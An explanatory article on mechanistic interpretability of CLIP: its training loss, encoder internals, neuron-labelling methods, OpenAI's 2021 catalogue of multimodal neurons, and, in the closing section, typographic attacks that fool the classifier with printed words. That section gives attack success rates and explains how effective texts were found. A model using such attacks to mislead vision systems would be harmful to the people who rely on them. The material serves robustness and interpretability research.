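# Reverse-engineering CLIP: what its neurons reveal and what that offers for transparency

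## How CLIP works and which of its parts can be examined

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that measure how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 in the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and put the code and trained models online. Other groups have since trained their own versions, such as the OpenCLIP models. Anyone can download one of these networks, run a picture through it and record every number it computes. Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have used that access to work out what the individual parts do.

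### Training on captions

A typical image classifier of the 2010s had a fixed list of categories, and adding one meant collecting and labelling more pictures. OpenAI instead trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. The company never released this dataset. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of how CLIP filters training data, OpenAI gathered it with 500,000 web queries.

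A CLIP model contains two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Both vectors lie in one joint image-text space, so they can be compared directly. The measure is cosine similarity. For an image I with vector u and a text t with vector v,

sim(I, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

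The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Their lengths cancel out.

Training proceeds in batches. For k images and their k captions the model computes all k² similarities, of which k belong to true pairs and the rest to false ones. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is for image number i

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s · sim(Iᵢ, tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s · sim(Iᵢ, tⱼ)) ]

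The numerator holds the true pair, and the denominator sums over all captions in the batch. The loss therefore falls when the true pair's similarity rises or the false pairs' similarities drop. A second term scores each caption against all the images in the same way, and training averages the two terms. The model learns the scale factor s along with its other parameters, up to a ceiling of 100. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that a larger s exaggerates small differences between true and false pairs.

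This loss does not specify what the encoders should represent. It rewards them for representing anything that helps match a picture with its caption, such as the shape of a dog, the face of a politician, the style of a painting or a word printed on a shop sign. If captions on the web tie a nationality to a stereotype, the loss rewards the encoders for learning that too. Researchers therefore have to examine a trained CLIP model to find out what it represents.

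### Classifying without examples

A user can sort pictures with CLIP by writing one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and checking which caption's vector is closest to each picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no example pictures.

Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.27 with the dog caption and 0.24 with the cat caption. CLIP multiplies these by its scale of 100 to get 27 and 24. The softmax function then turns them into shares by raising e to each number and dividing each result by their sum, so the shares depend only on the difference between the two numbers, which is 3. Since e³ is about 20.1, the share for "dog" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 1), or about 95%. Without the scale, the share for "dog" would be only 50.7%.

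A small difference in similarity can therefore produce a confident answer. In an example from the usage notes for OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model sorts a picture into one of 100 categories, giving 65.3% to snake, 12.3% to turtle and 3.8% to sweet pepper. The gap between snake and turtle corresponds to a cosine difference of about 0.017. A component that changes the image vector only slightly can therefore change the answer, which matters for the later experiments that switch components off. The percentages are also relative to the captions supplied, so the dog-or-cat classifier above would still divide 100% between dog and cat if it were shown a horse.

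The method works well for something so simple. OpenAI reports that on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP matched the original ResNet-50, an established image classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training pictures.

### Present uses

Most people who depend on a CLIP-style encoder in 2026 never see it, because it sits inside a larger system. A multimodal language model, such as a chatbot that accepts pictures, usually has one as its vision part. The encoder converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. Qin and colleagues (January 2026) call CLIP arguably the default choice for this job. *Unified Pix Token And Word Token Generative Language Model* (2026) lists Kimi 2.5 and Qwen2.5-VL among the open models that build on SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP with a different loss. In *A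 Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 vision encoders with three language models, and they stress that the encoder determines which visual information the language model receives.

That position is no longer secure. Kimi K3 trains its vision encoder from scratch together with the language model, and a few recent models have no encoder and take in raw image patches. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, found that an encoder trained from scratch does as well as a pretrained one when total compute is equal. Dropping the encoder is more contested. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, extrapolate from smaller runs that encoder-free models catch up at around 10²² arithmetic operations of training, roughly a thousandth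 of what a flagship model uses. Brown and colleagues trained with up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, and their encoder-free models still trailed on questions about pictures. These models also trailed at predicting captions for images they had not seen in training, so the choice of measure does not explain the disagreement. The two teams' networks did differ in design, and Chen and colleagues expect encoder-free models to catch up much later on captioning and reading text in pictures than on science and mathematics material. Both teams say that most multimodal models still have a separately pretrained encoder.

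CLIP is also used for search. *GRIP* (2026), a method for finding useful examples to put in a multimodal model's prompt, uses a CLIP encoder by default, although a plain vision transformer performed almost as well. Image generators have used CLIP as a component, and CLIP has shaped the data on which other models train. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that OpenAI's CLIP models were used to filter LAION-2B, a widely used public dataset of two billion image-text pairs. Such a filter discards pairs that CLIP scores as a poor match. The kinds of pairs that the original model systematically misjudged are therefore missing from LAION-2B or over-represented in it, which in turn affects the OpenCLIP models trained on it.

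### Inside the image encoder

Nearly all the research in the following sections concerns the image encoder, which OpenAI built in two designs.

According to *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026), almost every encoder of this type now uses a vision transformer. The transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. In ViT-L/14, each patch measures 14 by 14 pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patches. The transformer then uses a linear map to turn each patch into a vector, called a token, and adds a code for the patch's position. An additional token, the class token, doesn't represent any patch. It starts out the same for every picture, and its final value becomes the encoder's output.

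The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (24 in ViT-L/14), each with two parts. The first part is a set of attention heads, 16 per layer in this model. For each token, a head computes weights for all the tokens in the picture. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' contents. Only the heads move information between positions, for instance from a patch that shows a beak to the class token. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately.

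Both parts add their result to what the token already holds, and nothing gets overwritten. The running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix P maps the class token into the joint image-text space. Since everything on the way was addition, the final image vector is itself a sum:

image vector = P(starting value) + Σ P(attention outputs) + Σ P(MLP outputs)

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) splits the attention terms further, by head and by image patch, to measure how much each head contributed from each patch. The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which the paper treats separately. Each term counts only a component's direct effect and excludes any effect it has by changing the input of later layers.

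Neurons are in the MLPs. In its simplest form, a neuron multiplies each of several numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, where the products add up to 0.666. The function in this example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so the neuron's output, called its activation, is also 0.666. CLIP's vision transformer uses a smoother function called GELU. Because the MLP works on each token separately, a neuron has one activation per token, or 257 for a picture cut into 256 patches. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) explains that the neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the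 residual stream. The vector's direction is the same for every picture, so the picture changes only how much of that vector is added.

The older design is a ResNet, a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the picture, then further filters across the results, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. In studies of CLIP's ResNets, a neuron is one of these filters, usually in the last convolutional block, and its activation at a location is the value on its map after ReLU. Some researchers instead call the whole map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single point on it. The first study of CLIP's neurons concentrated on RN50x4, a mid-sized ResNet with 2,560 of these channels in its last block.

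An ordinary ResNet ends by averaging each feature map into one number. CLIP's ResNet uses attention pooling instead. It turns the locations into tokens, puts their average in front as a class token, adds position embeddings, and runs a single attention layer, keeping only the class token's output. So CLIP's ResNet has attention heads too, but only in this final layer.

A ResNet also adds each block's result to a running sum, but it then applies ReLU to the sum, which makes it hard to trace the output back to individual blocks. If one block contributes 3 and the next −5, the total is −2, which ReLU turns into 0. There is no sensible way to divide that zero between the two blocks. In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) could therefore get an exact split of the output only from the last block onwards.

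### Finding out what a neuron responds to

An activation of 0.666 means little by itself. The most direct way to interpret it is to run many thousands of pictures through the network, sort them by the neuron's activation and look at the top ones, called the neuron's dataset examples. These are real images, and a researcher can also inspect the middle and bottom of the ranking. The examples can be ambiguous, however, because things occur together in photographs. If all the top pictures show dogs on grass, a researcher cannot tell from them alone whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass.

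Feature visualisation gets around this by generating an image that strongly activates the neuron. An algorithm starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's activation, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron but looks like nothing recognisable, so researchers add constraints, such as shifting and rotating the image slightly at every step. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which developed these techniques on Google's GoogLeNet classifier, shows how researchers can use optimised images and dataset examples to correct each other. The optimised image for one neuron looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated a varied set of images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and fur seemed the better description. The dataset examples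 supported this, since they included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur.

Both methods show which inputs produce a high activation, but not whether the rest of the network uses it. To test that, researchers remove a component and measure how much performance drops, which is called ablation. The crude version sets the activation to zero. Feucht and Bau report that zeroing a single neuron associated with snow in a scene-classification network cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percentage points. Most CLIP studies use mean-ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over many images. This removes what the component contributes about the particular image but keeps its output at a typical level, so later layers do not receive an abnormal value. A large drop in accuracy is good evidence that the component matters, but a small drop is harder to interpret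 because many neurons in CLIP carry overlapping information and others can compensate for the loss.

### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons fit no single description. *Feature Visualization* found one in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. In CLIP's vision transformer, Gandelsman and colleagues found neurons that combine ships with cars, among other mixtures. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make it harder to understand a network by examining its neurons one at a time.

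The leading explanation is superposition, which proposes that networks store more features (properties of the input that the network represents) than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a small network to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

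This arrangement causes interference between features. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31, so one feature at full strength looks like each of its neighbours at about a third. That is tolerable if features rarely occur together and a function like ReLU can cut off the weak false signals. The arrangement works much better with more dimensions. A space with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

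The activation functions GELU and ReLU act on each neuron separately, which somewhat encourages features to line up with individual neurons during training. The residual stream has no preferred axes, because rotating the whole stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the model's computation unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in individual MLP neurons, but in the residual stream they look for it in any direction.

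How far this applies to CLIP is an open question. The counting argument itself is sound. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) restates it as a pigeonhole problem, in which a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But nobody has an independent count of CLIP's features, and "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues define features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit the definition is slightly circular. They also call it "very unclear" what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. If superposition occurs in CLIP, a catalogue of neurons will always mix some features together. Researchers who suspected this turned to sparse autoencoders, which look for features across many neurons at once.

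### Comparing internal vectors with text

With most vision models, such an analysis ends with a person looking at pictures and naming what they share. CLIP's components can instead be matched to text, because the terms in the sum for the image vector all lie in the joint image-text space, into which the text encoder also maps sentences. A researcher can compute the dot product of one attention head's contribution with the vectors of thousands of phrases and see which score highest. If these are "an isosceles triangle" and "an oval", the head probably has to do with shapes. Bu and Gandelsman draw their candidates from the 30,000 most common English words, and no one has to inspect the components individually.

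Unlike CLIP, an ordinary classifier has an output space with one axis per category, so its parts can be described only in terms of those categories. A head that responds to shapes or to where a photograph was taken would show up as a slight preference for certain categories, such as particular dog breeds.

The labels call for some caution because one phrase always ranks first, even when none on the list fits, and because nobody fully understands the text encoder that produces the scores. Qin and colleagues still describe CLIP's vectors as dense and opaque, and their individual numbers have no obvious meaning. The comparison with phrases is also most direct for parts that feed straight into the output. A neuron in a middle layer of the vision transformer acts mainly through later attention heads, so researchers have to trace its contribution through those heads before comparing it with any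 phrase.

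## The 2021 catalogue of CLIP's neurons

In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI published *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a long study of what CLIP's neurons respond to. Goh, Olah and colleagues concentrated on the last convolutional layer of RN50x4, just before the attention pooling. They found neurons that respond to one subject in many forms, such as photographs of a person, cartoons of that person and the person's printed name.

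The paper calls these neurons multimodal, which can be misleading because they are all in the image encoder. A neuron that responds to the word "spider" is responding to a picture of those letters, and the text encoder plays no part. Neurons in earlier image classifiers responded to a much narrower range of images. A person detector in GoogLeNet responds to photographs of faces but barely to drawings of faces or to text.

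Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP models of every size. They also found similar neurons in an experimental version that OpenAI had trained to write captions word by word, so the neurons probably don't depend on the contrastive loss. Feature visualisation worked poorly on the largest models, and the team could not explain why.

### How the team labelled a neuron

Much of the work began with dataset examples, the images from a dataset that activate a neuron most. Two of the researchers, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, came across the first multimodal neuron by looking through such images.

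The team then rendered individual English words as images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most strongly. This takes little compute, and the results are easy to interpret. For example, a neuron for the colour yellow responds to "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The results also gave some idea of how well CLIP reads. One neuron for positive sentiment responds to "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat", although OpenAI had filtered the training data for English. The team found no such case in a non-Latin script. Chinese or Arabic writing activates the neuron for the matching part of the world, but CLIP does not seem to extract the meaning of the words.

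Feature visualisation needed a change. A neuron that responds to faces, logos and printed words has several facets, and an optimiser that has to put them all into one image tends to produce a jumble or show only one of them. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had dealt with this in an ordinary classifier by producing one image for each cluster of training pictures, which gave them ten different views of what activates a "bell pepper" neuron. They saw no distinct facets in the first two layers and increasingly varied ones from the third layer on. Goh and colleagues wanted to choose the facet themselves. Their method, faceted feature visualisation, searches for the image x that maximises

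f(g(x)) + wᵀ ( g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)) )

Here g(x) is the list of activations that the image produces in a lower layer, and f computes the neuron's activation from that list. The first term is therefore the neuron's activation, which ordinary feature visualisation maximises. The vector w comes from a small classifier that the researchers trained on the lower layer's activations alone to tell pictures of a theme, such as faces, from general pictures. The gradient ∇f(g(x)) measures how much increasing each lower-layer activation would raise the neuron's activation, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

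The gradient makes the second term count only activations that affect the neuron. For example, two lower-layer activations typical of faces might each have the value 2 and a weight of 1 in w. The neuron depends on one of them, with a gradient of 0.5, but not on the other, whose gradient is 0. The second term is then 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 1, all from the first activation. The simpler term wᵀg(x) would give 4, and half of that would reward a face-like detail that doesn't affect the neuron. The team tried the simpler version and got far worse images. Even the better version pushes every image towards the chosen theme, so a face in the result shows what kind of face activates the neuron, but not how closely the neuron is tied to faces.

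All these tools focus on what activates a neuron most. To cover weaker activations too, the team borrowed a procedure from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a study of GoogLeNet neurons that respond to curved lines. They divided the neuron's range of activations, from the most negative to the highest, into bands of equal width and drew a fixed number of images from each. They had to search millions of images to fill the outermost bands. A person then sorted the images into categories without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images in this way for three of CLIP's neurons. He did know what the team suspected each neuron represented, however, and that suspicion helped shape the categories.

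The resulting plots show a neuron's precision, which is the share of images at a given activation that belong to a category, but not its recall, which is the share of all images in the category that activate the neuron. This is because each band is represented by the same number of images, although activations near zero are far more common than strong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 images out of a million fall in the top band and 90 of them show Donald Trump, so precision there is 90%. If one in a thousand of the other 999,900 images also shows him but barely activates the neuron, it misses about 1,000 pictures of him, and recall is 90 / 1,090, or 8%. Someone who labels 50 images from the band around zero would still have a 95% chance of seeing none of those pictures.

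Cammarata and colleagues gave no recall figure for their curve neuron because labelling errors among the many weak activations would have dominated it. They instead weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the neuron's average output. On that measure, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55%.

### A sample of 50

To estimate how much of the layer is interpretable, Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons by hand. They judged 76% of them interpretable and another 18% polysemantic, with facets that were each interpretable. They could not interpret the remaining 6%, or three neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 64 to 88%, which accounts only for sampling error. The researchers were judging labels they had proposed themselves, and a stricter panel might have found fewer neurons interpretable. Goh told Kahn (2021), for *Researchers are peering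 inside computer brains. What they've found will surprise you*, that the findings were "maybe evidence" that neural networks are "not as incomprehensible as we might think".

The team grouped the neurons it understood into families, including emotions, religions, holidays, brands, art styles, seasons and historical periods. OpenAI also lists several neurons that seem to count things and one that responds to signs of digital editing. A few respond mainly to spelling. One of these responds to words ending in "-ing", and its activation drops roughly in line with the number of letters that would have to change to give a word that ending. Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to oddly related things, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

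Hardly any of these neurons respond to only one thing. The Barack Obama neuron also responds, more weakly, to Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron responds to breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare them to topics in a word embedding, a table of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The comparison fits CLIP's training on captioned images, since a caption for a picture of breakfast may well contain the word "morning".

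### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

The best-known entry in the catalogue is neuron 244, which responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, real spiders and the printed word "spider". No shared shape or colour could account for this, since the printed word looks nothing like the animal or the costume.

The 2021 paper compared it with a finding from neuroscience. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) studied eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. In the morning each patient saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. Later the researchers showed them three to eight different views of whatever had produced a response. They recorded 993 units, each of which was either one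 neuron or a few whose signals they could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded consistently to different views of the same person or thing. Eight units responded to pictures of a person or thing and also to its written name, but to no other name.

One unit in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to pictures of other people in that costume.

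The likeness extends to associations. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a neuron for Jennifer Aniston that also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. CLIP has no Aniston neuron, but its *Friends* neuron responds to her. According to *An extension of the localist representation theory*, another patient's neuron responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

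Neither team thought it had found one neuron per concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues pointed out that some units responded to two different people. They also argued that if each neuron responded to only one subject, they would have been very unlikely to find a picture that triggered one in half an hour with fewer than a hundred pictures. Goh and colleagues avoided the term "grandmother neuron", the traditional name for a cell devoted to one familiar person, and worried that even "concept neuron" would lead readers to read too much into CLIP's neurons.

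The proportions in the two studies are hard to compare because nobody can show a patient millions of pictures. Under 1% of the human units responded to a written name as well as a picture, while three quarters of the sampled CLIP neurons had a readable meaning. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 314 that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the written name. They note that any of the silent units might have been in this group if the right picture had been in the set.

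The patients in their study had memorised a short story built from the pictures. When they recalled it, these cells in the hippocampus and amygdala became active in the seconds before the matching picture appeared on the screen. CLIP's neurons cannot do this, because each one computes its activation only from the picture currently going through the network, with no memory of earlier ones.

Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, tested the comparison with brain scans of five people who had each viewed 50 pictures 35 times. Scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the researchers compared patterns. For every pair of pictures, they measured how much the brain responses differed and how much a network's vectors differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. As a group, four image models trained with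 text or sound fitted the hippocampus better than image-only models or language models did, but CLIP alone was not significantly better than an ordinary ResNet. The signal was also faint. Patterns over the whole hippocampus were not consistent across the five people, and the analysis relies on the region's 30 most active voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides it. The results modestly support the idea that training on several kinds of data makes a network more like the hippocampus, but they have little bearing on neuron 244.

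### The Donald Trump neuron

Donald Trump is the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. The neuron responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. For the blind labelling, the team collected about 650 images across the neuron's whole range of activation. They measured activation in standard deviations from zero because the raw numbers have no natural scale. More than 90% of the images above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump.

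The team searched the web for pictures of eleven well-known people giving a speech at a microphone and compared the Trump neuron's median activation for each person. They used the same kind of scene for everyone so that podiums and suits would not determine the result. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, activated the neuron, but more weakly than Trump did. The team describes the pattern as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. Starting with the person and then measuring the activation also avoids some of the trouble with recall, although an image search may not return typical pictures.

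The labeller noticed that images of black and gay rights consistently gave strongly negative values. There were only four such images, so the team took the top ten search results for "black rights" and for "gay rights" without checking their activations first. These were also negative, mostly between three and six standard deviations below zero, with rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. among the lowest. All these values are from before ReLU sets them to zero. They are evidence of how the network computes the neuron's activation, but the attention pooling that follows receives only a zero for these images, as it does for any other picture that fails to activate the neuron.

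### Neurons for parts of the world

Other neurons respond to many things associated with a geographic region, such as the names of its countries and cities, its architecture, clothing, wildlife and script, and the faces of its most common ethnic group. Many also respond to the region's location on a world map, even without labels. The regions vary in size. One neuron covers the Northern Hemisphere and responds to bears, moose and coniferous forest, while others cover only the west coast of the United States.

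The team counted regional neurons using the words drawn as pictures. In RN50x4, 64 neurons, or 2.5%, had only geographic terms among their top five words. This count misses neurons whose top words are only indirectly geographic, such as "hockey" for Canada, so the team also estimated how many neurons with fewer geographic terms were regional. The resulting estimate was about 4% of neurons, or as much as 8% with a looser definition. The regions vary between models. Every model has an Australia neuron, but some have no separate neuron for the United Kingdom, which seems to fall under a Europe neuron.

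RN50x4 has three neurons for different parts of Africa, about 4% of its regional neurons, although the continent has roughly 15% of the world's population. The researchers admitted that they knew too little about the region to understand the finer differences between the three. They had to look up the word "Imbewu", which appeared in one feature visualisation and is the title of a South African television drama.

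"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" examines one of the three in detail, using more than 400 labelled images. It calls this the East Africa neuron, but the label is doubtful because the word that activates it most is "Ghana", a West African country. The neuron's strongest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium activations are much more common and mostly relate to the ethnicity of the people pictured. The paper suggests that a flag is rare but strong evidence of a place, whereas nearly every photograph of people contains some weak evidence.

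This example shows that the images that activate a neuron most strongly can mislead. A researcher who looked only at those images would label the neuron "African flags and country names", but most of the pictures that activate it do so because of people's appearance. The difference matters a good deal to anyone looking for bias. The catalogue contains several troubling associations, including a Middle East neuron that also responds to terrorism.

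### How neurons combine

To test how well neuron activations could be used to classify images, Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on ImageNet that adds up weighted activations, and limited it to about three neurons for each of the 1,000 categories. The correct category was among its top five guesses for 56.4% of the pictures, which was poor for 2021 but far above the 0.5% expected from random guessing. In this classifier, a bird neuron raises the scores for bald eagle, magpie and albatross, and a stringed-instrument neuron raises those for violin, banjo and guitar. These groups roughly follow the hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its categories, although CLIP was never shown that hierarchy. Goh and colleagues suggest that such a hierarchy may be universal in learning systems. A simpler possibility is that captions often use general words like "bird", so learning them was useful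 in CLIP's training.

CLIP normally classifies with captions, and there the weights come from the text encoder. To read them off, the team needed a formula that connects each neuron with each caption. The obstacle is the attention pooling. If xᵢ is the vector of the 2,560 activations at location i and Aᵢ is the attention weight for that location, the pooling computes

y = W_o Σ Aᵢ W_v xᵢ = W_o W_v (Σ Aᵢ xᵢ)

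where W_o and W_v are fixed matrices. The weights Aᵢ change from picture to picture, so the formula as a whole is not linear. But they always add up to 1. If every location held the same vector x, the sum in brackets would equal x whatever the weights were, and the pooling would amount to multiplying x by a fixed matrix. Under that assumption the score for an image and a caption becomes

score = x_imgᵀ W x_text / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

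with a single matrix W. Mathematicians call the numerator bilinear, because it is linear in the image when the caption is fixed and linear in the caption when the image is fixed. For a fixed caption, W x_text is a list of 2,560 numbers, one for each neuron, and each number is the amount by which that neuron's activation raises or lowers the match.

The team used this to find out how CLIP copes with emotions. It has dozens of emotion neurons, but English has many more words for emotions than that. They put a list of such words into sentences like "i am feeling bored" and "a photo of me with a bored expression on my face", and computed W x_text for each sentence. A sparse regression then picked out the few neurons that best distinguished each emotion from the rest. Among the results were

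bored = relaxed + grumpy

jealous = success + grumpy

intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

surprised = celebration + shock

Objects come into it as well. "Powerful" draws on a lightning neuron, and "embarrassed" on a neuron for the years 2000 to 2012.

These sums simplify what the model computes. The researchers removed by hand the neurons that respond to fragments of text. The regression also selects neurons that distinguish each emotion from the others on the list, so "relaxed + grumpy" describes how boredom differs from those emotions, and the full set of weights for "bored" is much longer. The calculation starts from the caption, so it shows which neurons would raise the score for "bored", but not whether CLIP can recognise a bored person.

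Goh and colleagues call the approximation "somewhat extreme", because real images vary from one part to another. They checked the emotion sums on the actual model. For each sum, they ran a blank image through the network, raised the activation of the top neuron in the last layer, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up. This is causal evidence that the neuron pushes the score in the predicted direction. However, they tested only one neuron at a time on a blank image, and did not test the size of the effect or whether the effects of several neurons add up.

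The formula above simplifies by assuming that a neuron always pushes the image vector in the same direction. Bu and Gandelsman later measured the effect of this simplification in RN50x16, a larger model, by tracing each neuron's exact route through the separate heads of the attention pooling. When they limited each neuron to its single best direction, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With four directions per neuron it was 70.0%, and when each combination of neuron and head had its own direction, accuracy did not fall. One neuron in that model responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through one particular head is largest for butterflies on clothing. A single label per neuron is therefore a good first approximation, but it loses some detail.

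### What has no neuron of its own

The catalogue leaves out much of what CLIP can do. Goh and colleagues stress that the vast majority of the people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own. CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons, often including neurons for related people. For example, the Trump neuron responds weakly to Mike Pence, and that response is part of how CLIP represents Pence. Whether a person has a neuron depends partly on chance, but appearing often in the training data and provoking strong reactions seem to help. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues suspect that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron too.

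Members of the OpenAI team ran their own photographs through CLIP and found that it could often tell when one came from San Francisco, and sometimes even from which neighbourhood. They searched for a San Francisco neuron and found none. They also could not break the city down into neurons with meanings like "California" and "city", in the way that boredom breaks down into relaxed and grumpy. They believed that the activations contained the information, perhaps as a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated arrangement, and left the search for it to others.

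## Written words that mislead CLIP, and a defence found inside the model

Many of CLIP's neurons respond to a thing and also to its written name, so a word in a picture can have some of the same effect as the thing. OpenAI found a finance neuron, number 1330, that responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". The researchers demonstrated what they called a typographic attack by printing dollar signs over a photograph of a dog, which CLIP then classified as a piggy bank.

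A written word can change the answer without removing the real object from the image vector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of an apple has a similarity of 0.25 with the caption "an apple" and 0.15 with "an iPod". A note reading "iPod" on the fruit might raise the similarity with "an iPod" to 0.28 and leave the similarity with "an apple" at 0.25. The iPod caption then leads by 0.03, which gives it a share of about 95%, as for the dog in the earlier example.

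### The tests of 2021

Goh and colleagues tried this with a real apple. CLIP recognised it as a Granny Smith, but when they attached a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on it, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty.

To measure how often such attacks work, the team ran an automated test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. A program printed a short text at the same eight places on each picture, and the attack succeeded if the target category ranked first. Pictures that CLIP had already put in that category did not count. The team classified the pictures with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to sort pictures from CLIP's activations. Without any added text, it got 74.2% of the pictures right.

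| Target category | Printed text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a 97% success rate and changed about 7% of the pixels. The team had searched for texts that worked, so these rates don't apply to an arbitrary word. It found "shark" by trying short category names, and "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to text. The success of the second method is good evidence for the neuron-based explanation. A linear probe never receives the names of its categories, so the word "meow" can only work by producing some of the activations that pictures of cats produce.

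Text can also push CLIP towards the right answer. Stanislav Fort added a handwritten label with the correct category to every test picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten categories. According to a summary by Rohin Shah, then a researcher at DeepMind, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100%.

Goh and colleagues compared the attacks with the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. CLIP made many errors on such pictures. A person can take longer over a difficult case, but CLIP does the same amount of computation for every picture.

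### Whether the question is at fault

In his *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah warned against concluding that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod". CLIP had to complete a caption with a single ImageNet category, and no category describes an apple with a note on it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied with links to informal demonstrations where better captions considerably reduced the errors. In the invented example above, the caption "an apple with a note saying iPod" might have a similarity of 0.33, which would give it more than 99% of the share.

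The objection is right that the image vector still represents the apple, and a suitable caption can reveal it. But caption wording cannot explain the success rates in the table, because a linear probe uses no captions. The probe does have to choose a single category, so that part of the objection still applies.

Using OpenAI's recommended caption templates doesn't solve the problem either. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 photographs of objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, and tested 99 CLIP-type models on them with those templates. Each model only had to choose between the object and the word on the note, yet accuracy was on average about 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the word covered up. A caption that mentions the note might help, but the user would have to expect a note and guess what it says.

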